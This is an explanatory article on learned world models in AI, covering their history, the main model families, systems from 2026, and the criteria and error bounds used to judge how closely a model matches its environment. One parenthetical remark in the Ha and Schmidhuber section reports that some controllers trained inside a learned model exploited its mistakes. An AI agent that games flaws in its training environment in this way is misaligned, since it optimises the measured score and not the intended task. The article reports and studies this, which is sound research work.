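# Learned world models in AI: what it means for a model to match its environment, and how the match is tested

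## What a learned world model is

A world model is a learned system that predicts how an environment changes, usually given the actions that an agent takes in it. The environment may be real, like a kitchen, or simulated, like a video game. Engineers build world models mainly so that a robot or program can compare the predicted results of possible actions before choosing one, and so that it can practise on predictions when practice in the environment itself would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Both uses depend on the model's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the environment by a stated criterion. Researchers use several criteria, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

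### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup across a table onto a coaster. The *state* of the environment is whatever determines its future: where the cup is, how fast it is moving, how much coffee is in it, and how slippery the tabletop is. The robot gets only an *observation* of the state, such as a camera image, which shows where the cup is but not how heavy it is. An *action* here is one push, with a direction and a force.

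After each push, the environment enters a new state. The *transition function*, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of the next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. For a half-full cup and a firm push near the rim, P might assign a probability of 0.9 to the cup sliding ten centimetres and 0.1 to it tipping over.

Partial observability is the gap between the state and what the agent can observe of it. An empty cup and a full one may look the same to the camera but respond differently to the same push. Memory helps because an agent that remembers how the cup responded to one gentle push can tell roughly how heavy it is. For this reason, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a *policy* as a rule that maps the whole history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability for each possible next action. Zhu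 adds that history can be useful even when the physical state is fully visible, because past transitions help to identify the dynamics of an unfamiliar environment. The formal name for this setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

The *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as 1 when the cup reaches the coaster and −1 if it tips. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a policy that gets the cup to the coaster on the third push collects a return of 0.81. An agent that knew P and the reward rule exactly could in principle compute its best policy without touching the cup. A learned world model estimates P, or as much of it as the task requires, from data.

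### From Craik to neural networks

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Similar ideas appeared in control theory and in classical robot planning, where engineers gave machines internal models of geometry and of the consequences of actions.

Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes his design as a controller with an added module, the world model, which learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. The term became common in deep learning only after Ha and Schmidhuber built a version with modern networks in a 2018 paper, also titled *World Models*. They presented it as a distillation of papers from 1990 to 2015,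 and it is still the easiest version to examine part by part.

### One model, step by step

Ha and Schmidhuber's main example is a car-racing game viewed from above, but the same steps would serve for the cup.

1. Encode the observation. One network compresses each camera image into a short vector z, and a partner network redraws the image from z. Training reduces the difference between the original and the redrawn image. In the racing game z has 32 numbers.
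2. Predict the next latent state. (*Latent* means that the numbers are learned features that nobody defined in advance.) A recurrent network, which carries a memory h from step to step, takes z and the action a and outputs a distribution P(z′ | a, z, h) over the next vector. The output is a mixture of several bell curves, because one best guess would often be wrong in a particular way. A cup nudged at the table's edge either stays or falls, and the average of those two outcomes is a cup hanging in the air.
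3. Read something out. The decoder can turn z′ back into a picture for people to look at. Many world models also predict the reward at this point. In the racing game Ha and Schmidhuber's did not: only the controller, the small part that picks actions, had access to rewards.
4. Feed the prediction back. The program samples one z′ from the distribution, treats it as if it had come from the camera, picks the next action and predicts again.

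A sequence of predictions made this way is called a *rollout*. From the second step on, the model predicts from its own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later prediction.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving as training data. They trained the encoder first, then the predictor, and last the controller, which has only 867 parameters, compared with more than four million in the encoder network. The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 consecutive trials. A controller that received only z scored 632, with a spread of 251, and wobbled off the track at sharp corners. A controller that also received the predictor's memory h scored 906, with a spread of 21.

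That result is evidence that learning to predict produces useful features. It is not much evidence about the accuracy of rollouts, because the controller never rolled the model forward to plan. A second experiment put more weight on them. In a shooting game where the agent must dodge fireballs for as long as possible, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's rollouts, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game, where it worked. (Some controllers also learned to exploit the model's mistakes, a problem that returns with accuracy outside the training data.)

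### What the main families predict

Later systems mostly keep this loop but differ in what the network has to predict during training. That choice determines which features of the environment training pushes the model to capture accurately.

The closest descendants are latent dynamics models, the best known of which are the Dreamer agents. They predict the next latent state and train it so that the next image and the reward can both be recovered from it. The agent then learns its policy from latent rollouts, without generating images. Zidan and colleagues credit the series with scaling from simple control tasks to diverse domains with a single algorithm. But training a model to reconstruct the whole image makes it use capacity on the grain of the tabletop as well as on the cup.

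DeepMind's MuZero, a game-playing system, does not predict images. It predicts three quantities that its search uses: the reward, the value (the return to expect from a given position onwards) and the policy (which moves the search is likely to select). Training runs the model forward along moves actually played and corrects these three predictions. Zidan and colleagues report that MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without access to the explicit rules. The training objective does not require the hidden vector to resemble the board. A MuZero trained to push a cup could therefore plan well without representing the cup's colour, but it could not then plan for a task that depends on colour, such as pushing the red cup.

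Action-controlled video models, by contrast, predict everything the camera would show. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a distribution over future frames given the current observation, a sequence of actions and, where there is one, a language instruction. Training compares generated frames with recorded ones. Google DeepMind's Genie models are examples. A user presses a key or types a request, and the model generates what comes next. Hou and colleagues point out that video keeps spatial and contact detail that a compact state may lose, but is harder to get right because it has to look real, stay coherent over time, follow the actions and be physically plausible.

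Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict embeddings, which are the vectors that an encoder computes from an image. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed the design in 2022. Suppose the encoder turns the current image into z and the next image into z′, and a predictor F guesses z′ from z and the action a. In its simplest one-step form the training loss is

‖F(z, a) − z′‖² + λ · R(Z).

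The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the embedding of what actually happened. If this were the only term, the encoder could map every image to the same vector, and the predictions would always be correct but useless. Researchers call this collapse. The term R(Z) discourages it by pushing a batch of embeddings Z to spread out, for instance into a round Gaussian cloud, and λ sets the weight of this term. Because the encoder and predictor learn together, training also pushes the encoder to drop whatever the predictor cannot predict. Planning is also faster without generating pixels. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the robot-control model V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning by generating pixels under comparable conditions.

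The last family consists of large language models, which are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text rather than to model an environment. Text is full of accounts of what people did and what happened as a result, so a network that continues "she pushed the full cup too hard and" is in effect predicting a transition. Zhu argues that the same objective can teach a network to forecast the results of actions in one context and to choose actions in another. If such a network holds knowledge of an environment's states and rules, it has an *implicit world model*. Zidan and colleagues are doubtful, writing that language models generally lack persistent representations of the world's state. Both arguments are general, so finding out whether a particular network has an implicit world model requires examining its internals or testing it.

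### Narrow and broad uses of the term

Because these families differ so much, researchers disagree about which models count as world models. In model-based reinforcement learning, the term is commonly used narrowly to mean a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Hou and colleagues use a similarly narrow definition for robotics. They require a world model to predict how the future changes under the robot's actions, in a form that helps the robot decide what to do, so generating plausible video is not enough on its own.

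That restriction matters because planning needs *interventional predictions*, which are predictions of what would happen if an agent took a given action. Suppose a video model is trained on thousands of hours of people in kitchens. People rarely shove a brimming cup, so most pushes in the footage end well, and the model may learn that pushed cups slide and stay upright. This is fine as a forecast of what usually follows a push, but it could be badly wrong about what would happen if a robot shoved whichever cup was in front of it.

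The broad usage covers any learned predictor of future states, whether or not it takes actions into account. Zhu goes further, including any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition covers what people in the field build, but it excludes very little, since, as Zhu notes, even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. The narrow usage is also less precise than it first looks, because Hou and colleagues count language instructions as actions and mostly treat the video stream as the state.

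In June 2026, World Labs, a company that generates three-dimensional scenes, proposed sorting world models by what they output. A *renderer* outputs observations, in the form of pixels for people to look at. A *simulator* outputs state, including geometry and physics that other software can compute on. A *planner* outputs actions. A renderer would show the cup from a new angle, a simulator would work out where the cup goes when pushed, and a planner would move the hand.

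The sorting helps buyers and testers distinguish flaws in appearance from flaws in physics. In World Labs' example, a rendered city can look perfect from the air but fail when someone tries to drive through it. The sorting fits the research families less well, because the latent vectors in Dreamer, MuZero and the JEPAs are neither pixels nor explicit geometry, and most researchers would call World Labs' "planner" a policy. World Labs also argues that simulators, the category in which it places its own product Marble, matter most of the three. It expects the boundaries between the categories to collapse, and Zhu gives a mathematical reason why they might. A policy, a forward model and an inverse model (which infers the action behind an observed change) are all conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and observations, so a single network could learn all of them.

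### Systems in late 2026

The newest major release among action-controlled video models is Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 October 2026. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) introduced an experimental prototype that gave paying subscribers in the United States access to its predecessor, Genie 3, that January. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists the new model's features as real-time interaction, sound, "advanced physics", natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, advertises photorealistic worlds that users create from text and image prompts, then explore and reshape as they run. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes and that longer sessions can still produce visual inconsistencies.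 Google calls the model early and experimental, and only selected testers had access at launch. Consistency is also different from correct dynamics, since a cup can keep its shape and colour for two minutes and still slide twice as far as a real one would.

World Labs announced Atlas, a model that generates and reconstructs scenes, on 1 September 2026 and released it on 12 November, according to its *Research & Insights* page. Between those dates, the company announced that it was joining the chipmaker AMD.

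The most informative recent results for planning come from work on JEPAs. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), from LeCun's company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), New York University and others, stacks several JEPAs and trains all the levels together. One prediction step at each level covers twice as much time as a step at the level below. Planning starts at the highest level, which searches for a coarse sequence of moves whose predicted end lies close to the goal's embedding. The first predicted state on that path becomes a subgoal for the level below, and the lowest level outputs motor commands. After a few commands, the agent observes its environment again and replans.

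When a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze from camera images, using three levels raised its success rate from 18% to 73% and required less computation for planning. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks to recover facts about the scene from each level's embeddings. The robot's position in the maze was recoverable at every level, but the pose of its legs became less so towards the top. The legs swing many times faster than the body travels, which makes their pose hard to predict over long prediction steps, and the upper levels retain less information about it. The top level therefore matches the environment less closely than the bottom one when judged pixel by pixel. Even so, planning at several levels of detail worked better in the maze. With three levels, its success rate was nearly twice that of a comparable hierarchy confined to a single latent space.

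However, adding a third level made performance worse on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Of these benchmarks, Push-T is the most similar to the cup example. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is that Push-T episodes are short, so the three-level model could use only 58% of the training transitions available to the single-level one. All of these success rates come from simulation. For real robots, H-JEPA's plans have so far only been tested offline, on recordings.

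A success rate measures a world model and its planner together, so a low rate may be due to the planner. A follow-up from November 2026, *WARP-JEPA*, leaves trained hierarchical JEPAs frozen and changes only how the system searches for actions, using learned networks to propose plans instead of running gradient descent from scratch. On the maze with three levels, this raised success from 58.7% to 80.7%. The model and planner are even harder to separate in systems such as *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), which trains one network both to predict the next latent state and to propose actions. Its success rate on contact-rich tasks was 89.7%, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs.

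Developers have no common standard for comparing these systems. In December 2026 an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报's *世界模型*) described a review by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence of 102 public benchmarks for world models, robotics and self-driving. The academy found the benchmarks fragmented and often remote from practice, and some of the people who built them were also competing on them.

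## What it means for a model to match its environment

Any benchmark for world models presupposes some definition of a good match. Researchers work with at least four, and these can rank the same two models in opposite orders. (Two more specialised kinds of match, a mapping from a network's activations to world states and agreement in long-run statistics, come up later with sequence predictors and chaotic systems.)

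Suppose a traveller can cross a river by an old bridge or take a long detour. The bridge holds with probability 0.9. Crossing safely gives a reward of 10, falling in gives −100, and the detour always gives 1. The expected reward for crossing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the traveller should take the detour. If a learned model puts the chance of the bridge holding at 0.95, the expected reward becomes 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and a planner using the model would choose the bridge. The same model might also be very bad at predicting the colour of the sky, but that error would not affect the choice of route.

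### Equal predictive distributions

Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, call a world model faithful if

Pr_M(y | h, a) = Pr_★(y | h, a) for every history h and action a,

where y is the next observation and reward, M is the model and ★ is the environment. No agent could tell a faithful model from the real thing by interacting with it. The definition covers the sky as well as the bridge, since both are part of what the traveller observes.

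Learned models only approximate this, so researchers need a distance between the environment's distribution P and the model's distribution Q. One choice is total variation, ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)). KL matters most in practice because developers usually train a model to give the recorded transitions as high a probability as possible, which amounts to minimising KL averaged over the situations in the data. Situations missing from the data contribute nothing to that average.

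The two distances treat rare events differently. A model in which the bridge never fails is off by only 0.1 in total variation, but its KL divergence is infinite, because the model gives probability zero to an event that sometimes happens.

Neither distance tracks what an error costs the traveller:

| Model's error | Total variation | KL | Model's value for crossing | Route chosen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
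| Bridge holds with probability 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 4.5 | bridge | 2 |
| Bridge holds with probability 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.011 | −6.5 | detour | 0 |
| Bridge holds with probability 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.368 | −45 | detour | 0 |
| Sky grey on 10% of days, not 90% | 0.80 | 1.758 | −1 | detour | 0 |

The last column shows decision loss, which Lumbreras and colleagues define as the true value of the best action minus the true value of the action the model recommends. Crossing beats the detour only if the bridge holds with a probability above about 0.918, so any estimate below this threshold, however inaccurate, leads to the right route. The harmful error is also about 85 times smaller in KL than the harmless error about the sky. If the sky and the bridge are unrelated, a network too small to get both right would score better in training by correcting its error about the sky than by correcting its error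 about the bridge.

Predictive accuracy does limit the damage in principle. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound on the gap between the return J(π) that a policy π earns in the environment and the return Ĵ(π) that it earns in the model:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ [√2 γ R_max / (1 − γ)²] · (√ε_M + 2√ε_π).

Here R_max is the largest reward, ε_M is the model's average KL error on its data, and ε_π limits how far π departs from the policy that collected the data. The bound shrinks to zero as ε_M and ε_π do, but slowly. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, ε_M = 0.02, and π is the data-collecting policy itself, the bound on the error in the return is 18, even though the return cannot exceed 10.

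Making a model bigger does not always bring it arbitrarily close to faithful. Lumbreras and colleagues prove this by constructing environments in which every classical model with finite memory, however large, has an average value error above a fixed size along some possible sequence of events. A quantum model with a single three-level memory unit reproduces the same environments exactly. They built these environments for the proof, so the result does not show how common such cases are in practice.

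### Equal distributions under intervention

The interventional predictions that planning needs are hard to learn from recorded data, because people choose their actions for reasons. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, write the target as

P(o_{t+1:t+H} | h_t, do(a_{t:t+H−1})),

the distribution of the next H observations, given the history so far, when something outside the system sets the actions. The notation do(·) comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. A model trained only to continue recordings learns P(o_{t+1:t+H} | h_t) instead, which averages over whatever people tended to do next.

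Even when the log contains the actions, conditioning on them can give the wrong answer. Imagine a log of 1,000 approaches to a bend. On 100 of them, a car has stalled around the corner, where the driver can see it but the camera doesn't record it. Drivers brake on 90 of those 100 approaches and on 90 of the other 900. When there is a stalled car, the crash rate is 20% for drivers who brake and 80% for drivers who don't, and when there isn't one, nobody crashes.

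The log then contains 18 crashes in 180 approaches with braking (10%) and 8 crashes in 820 without (about 1%). A model that perfectly fits this log predicts that braking makes a crash about ten times as likely. But there would be 20 crashes in 1,000 approaches if every driver had to brake, and 80 if no driver could brake. The stalled car is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. Policies that imitate drivers can go wrong in a similar way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a classic case in which an imitator that sees the dashboard learns to brake whenever the brake light is already on, because a hazard on the road had caused both the light and the expert's braking.

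*WhatIf* (2026), which concerns robot manipulation, proves that a log does identify the effect of an action, so that P(s′ | h, a) = P(s′ | h, do(a)), under four assumptions. Two of them are mild: the environment responds to an imposed action as it would to the same action freely chosen, and imposing an action changes nothing except how the action came about. The other two often fail:

- No hidden confounding. Nothing outside the recorded history h influenced both the choice of action and the outcome.
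- Enough action coverage. The log includes the action in question, taken in situations like h.

The proof compares two averages over the hidden facts. The average under intervention weights each hidden fact by its probability given the history, while the average in the log weights it by its probability given both the history and the action. At the bend these probabilities differ, because learning that a driver braked raises the chance of a stalled car from 10% to 50%. They are the same if the action gives no information about the hidden fact beyond what the history gives. A log that omits the cup's weight is therefore usable if the robot chose its pushes from camera images alone, but not if a person steered the robot while feeling the weight.

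Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the confounding from a log. The log of the bend is compatible with any crash rate from 1.8% to 83.8% under universal braking, because it does not show what braking would have done on the 820 approaches where nobody braked. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this uncertainty by computing the worst case over all the transition rules that fit the log, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance of reaching a goal. The remedies that *WhatIf* lists require randomised actions, a record of what the decision-maker knew, or further assumptions about the confounder.

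Coverage is a separate problem. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) shows that effects can be unidentifiable from a log that omits an action, or from one that includes every action but omits a common cause. It also constructs a family of two-action environments in which one well-chosen experiment reveals which environment the agent is in, allowing it to make a perfect decision.

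Coverage is also a matter of degree. According to *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), when the actions taken in similar states barely vary, a model can predict well under the usual behaviour but have a much larger error for other actions. Simulators make it easy to vary the actions. *BranchDrive* (2026) tries thirteen preset driving policies from each traffic situation, but it recreates the situation by rerunning the route with the same settings, which does not restore the simulator's state exactly.

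Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few of the situations that matter for safety. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave driving models the opening moments of 100 scenes that ended in a collision, along with the path the recorded car then took. The models rarely predicted the crash. In Vista's predictions, the car in front kept pace with the recorded car, so the gap never closed, and in GEM's it accelerated away. A planner using such a model could not tell a dangerous path from a cautious one. This error is the opposite of the one at the bend, where the model exaggerated the danger of a safe action.

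Video without recorded actions tells us less about the effects of actions than an ordinary log does. A model trained on it can learn only what happens on average over the actions people took, unless another network guesses those actions from the images. Yu and colleagues argue that guessing does not restore identifiability, because the guesses contain errors and the footage does not record what the person knew or felt, such as the weight of a full cup. Resetting the scene does not help if the actions are still guessed from video, and any claim about their effects then depends on the whole pipeline, including the network that guesses them.

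### Bisimulation

An interventional match still gives the sky as much weight as the bridge. Bisimulation relaxes this by merging states that differ only in ways that never affect reward. In the definition that Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, take from earlier work by Givan, Dean and Greig, two states s and s′ are bisimilar if, for every action a,

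r(s, a) = r(s′, a), and P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every class C of bisimilar states.

A simple procedure finds the classes, even though their definition looks circular. It starts with all the states in one group and separates those with different rewards. It then keeps splitting any group whose states have different chances of moving into some existing group, and stops when no group can be split further. "At the bridge under a grey sky" and "at the bridge under a blue sky" stay in the same group throughout. They would separate if grey skies brought winds that weakened the bridge.

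Taken literally, the criterion is far too strict for learned models, since a bridge that holds with probability 0.9 is not bisimilar to one that holds with probability 0.9001. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to states in two different systems, which can be an environment and a model of it:

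d(s, s′) = max over a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W₁(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a); d) }.

W₁ is the least total effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where the effort of moving each unit of probability is the distance between the two outcomes under d itself. For the bridge, the model has to move 0.05 of probability between crossing and falling, two outcomes whose payoffs differ by 110. Leaving discounting aside, the distance is 0.05 × 110 = 5.5, which equals the model's error about the value of crossing. The error about the sky adds nothing to the distance. Total variation is the special case in which any two different outcomes are 1 apart, which is why it did not distinguish a fatal confusion from a trivial one.

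Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable values in the two systems differ by at most d. In the example they differ by 3.5, since the best achievable value is 1 in the environment and 4.5 in the model.

The model must still be accurate about every available action, because the criterion takes the maximum over a. If the traveller could also swim, a model that was badly wrong about swimming would be far from the environment by this measure, even if no sensible policy would choose to swim.

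### Value equivalence

*Value equivalence* lets the modeller name the policies that matter. It uses the Bellman update, a standard step in computing values. Start with any guess v at what each state is worth. The update for a policy π replaces it with the expected reward of one step plus the discounted guess for wherever that step leads:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ].

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if its updates T̃ agree with the true ones:

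T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Whether a model matches its environment depends on the choice of sets. The 0.95 model passes if Π contains only "take the detour", but fails once "cross the bridge" is added, because it gives 4.5 where the environment gives −1.

A model can also match its environment on average while getting the possible outcomes wrong. Suppose a third model contains no falls and predicts that crossing always leads to a muddy bank worth −1. It gives the right update for crossing and the right choice of route, but it is no use for estimating the chance of falling.

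Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models that pass. Grimm and colleagues show that with |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of transition rules that pass has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. With ten states, four actions and four independent policies, that limit is 200 dimensions for five independent functions and zero for ten, so with ten functions only the true transition rule passes.

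This freedom helps a model that is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They also compared the two approaches on small tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Training for value equivalence usually led to better policies, especially when the model's capacity was tightly limited. The results are less informative about large networks on simple tasks, where capacity is not the constraint.

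If V contains every possible function, it includes "1 if the sky is grey, 0 otherwise", so the model must again predict the sky. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes this problem by requiring only that the model give the correct value for each policy π in Π, ṽ_π = v_π. Many models can meet this requirement even if Π contains all policies, and features that don't affect reward, such as an image's background, may behave in any way in them. A policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment. This guarantee can fail if Π omits even one deterministic policy, because that policy may be the only optimal one, and planning in the model may then never find it.

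### Objective mismatch

World models are usually trained to predict accurately and then used for planning, but better prediction may not lead to better planning. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of the cart and pole and 2,400 of the "half cheetah", a simulated running robot. They compared the likelihood each model assigned to held-out data with the reward a planner earned by using it. Planners tended to earn more with models that were more accurate on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend for accuracy on data spread over the whole state space.

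They then took a cart-and-pole model that yielded a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly.

These results do not show that accuracy is unimportant. The attack shows that an accurate model *can* be bad for control, but it gives little evidence of how often training produces such a model by accident. The correlation on expert data suggests that accuracy does matter in the states a good policy visits. Consistent with this, Lambert and colleagues' remedy was to give more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance.

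Later work tried to bring the two objectives together. In *Mismatched No More* (2021), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues trained the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the expected return, and achieved performance competitive with earlier model-based methods. In 2023, Wei and colleagues sorted 46 papers that proposed solutions into four families, of which value equivalence was the most common. They call the link between model accuracy and policy performance highly nuanced, and some studies find that extra accuracy brings diminishing returns. In theory, learning from one-step transitions is optimal if the agent also tracks its uncertainty about the model, but tracking that uncertainty is generally intractable.

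The problem has since recurred in new settings. Yu and colleagues surveyed recent work on video and robotics models and found that papers repeatedly back claims about decision-making with weaker evidence, such as measures of image quality. They rank evidence from L0, visual plausibility, to L7, usefulness for optimising a policy. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing metrics for the simulated people that developers use to train robots. These metrics mostly score how closely the simulated people resemble real ones, not how much a robot learns from them.

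### Fidelity for a use, and for new uses

Yu and colleagues conclude that fidelity is only well defined relative to a declared use, including the policies and outcomes that the model has to get right. The bridge example supports this conclusion. No single ranking of the four models in the table above would suit both a traveller and a landscape painter, and a developer with limited capacity has to decide which user's needs to put first when fixing errors.

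But an error that is harmless in one use of a model can be harmful in another. Suppose someone hangs a net under the bridge, which reduces the penalty for falling from 100 to 20. Crossing is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, more than the detour. The model with a probability of 0.5 was harmless before, but it now puts the value of crossing at −5, so the traveller takes the detour and gets 6 less than by crossing. The model with 0.95, previously the only harmful one, now leads to the right choice. A model with the correct probability of 0.9 would have led to the right choice in both cases.

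In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues for general world models because all tasks and policies share one world, governed by one set of physical laws. Learning a separate model for each task, in Yang's view, fails to use what the tasks have in common. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that a mismatch between the model's objective and the policy's is often tolerable for a single fixed task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

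The best evidence on this comes from MuZero, a game-playing system that learns only to predict rewards, values and its own moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the true rules of three simple games with the models learned by 20 to 30 agents per game. The models were accurate over a step or two, but their errors grew with the length of the prediction, even for the agent's usual behaviour. The errors were larger for sequences of moves that the agent seldom made. In two of the games, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agent learned later, which limits how much planning can improve a policy.

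He and colleagues then removed the learned policy that steers MuZero's search towards familiar moves. Without it, planning in the learned model failed completely in two of the games and did much worse than planning with the true rules in the third. So part of MuZero's success comes from keeping its search where the model is accurate. The evidence is limited to three small games with deterministic rules. It shows that training a model for value equivalence does not always produce it, but the criterion itself could still be right.

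Each new task adds its own value functions to the set that a model must get right, and by Grimm and colleagues' 2020 result the set of acceptable models shrinks towards the true one. Wanting a model for every task therefore amounts to wanting one whose interventional distributions equal the environment's. It is still unclear how best to train for tasks that nobody has specified yet. He and colleagues suspect that losses with a richer training signal, such as reconstructing the whole observation, generalise better when data are scarce. That would be a practical reason to model even details that the current task doesn't require, such as the sky.

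## How prediction errors grow over many steps

Developers usually train a world model with teacher forcing, which means the network predicts each observation from the recorded history before it. The loss measures the difference between the predicted and recorded observations. In a rollout, the network receives its own predictions as inputs instead, and after enough steps these may not resemble anything in the training data.

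A low one-step error therefore leaves something important unmeasured: how much the model's output changes when its input is slightly wrong. Let f be the true transition rule and f̂ the model, both deterministic for simplicity, and let e_t be the distance between the predicted state ŝ_t and the true state s_t after t steps. Then

e_{t+1} ≤ ‖f̂(ŝ_t) − f̂(s_t)‖ + ‖f̂(s_t) − f(s_t)‖ ≤ L·e_t + ε.

Suppose a model's one-step error on real states is at most ε, and one prediction step can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of L, the model's Lipschitz constant. After H steps the error is then at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). If ε is 1 mm and L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 cm, however long the rollout. After 50 steps, it can reach 5 cm with L = 1 and about 1.16 metres with L = 1.1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar formula and concludes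 that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the learned dynamics contract. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the model's Lipschitz continuity plays a central role in both multi-step prediction error and value error, but teacher-forced tests measure ε and not L.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model starts from a real history and predicts what follows under given actions, usually the recorded ones. The tester can supply a fresh real observation at every step (teacher forcing) or let the model run on its own outputs (a rollout). The compounding ratio in *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on quadrotor drones, compares rollout error with teacher-forced error at the same horizon. This separates the error caused by feeding predictions back into the model from the difficulty of predicting later situations.

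In a closed-loop test, a policy chooses actions based on the model's predictions, so a prediction error can change the next action and, through it, all later predictions and actions. Yu and colleagues report that many world models do well in open-loop tests but much worse in closed-loop ones. One likely reason is that open-loop tests use recorded actions, which keep the rollout close to situations in the data. In a closed-loop test, a policy that reacts to a cup predicted in the wrong place may make a push unlike any in the data.

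Feedback can also reduce errors. A policy that steers the cup towards the coaster corrects small deviations, so the cup ends up on the coaster both in the model and in reality. With a fixed list of pushes, an early error of a millimetre would never be corrected. A model's errors in closed-loop use can therefore be larger or smaller than its open-loop score.

### The simulation lemma

A standard result called the simulation lemma turns one-step errors into errors of value. Suppose the rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and 1, and fix a policy. Suppose also that in every state the total variation between the true next-state distribution P and the model's distribution P̂ is at most d, meaning that the model puts at most a share d of the probability in the wrong place. Then the true value V and the model's value V̂ differ by at most

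γd / (1 − γ)².

The proof takes three steps.

1. Both values satisfy the same recursion, V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′), with P̂ and V̂ in place of P and V for the model. Subtracting one from the other gives V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P − P̂)(s′|s) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) (V(s′) − V̂(s′)).
2. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing a share d of the probability changes the expected next value by at most d/(1 − γ). If Δ is the largest value error in any state, the last sum is at most Δ.
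3. Hence Δ ≤ γd/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the bound.

For a model that is 99% right at every step (d = 0.01), the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, which is useful. Raising γ to 0.99 raises the bound to 99 out of a possible 100, which makes it almost uninformative.

Part of the trouble is the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion lets the model misplace a fresh share d at every step until the total passes 100%. They track the probability that is still in the right place instead. At least a share 1 − d of it survives each step, so at least (1 − d)^t remains after t steps, and the value error is at most

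1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)).

For d = 0.01 this gives 0.83 instead of 0.9 at γ = 0.9, and 49.7 instead of 99 at γ = 0.99.

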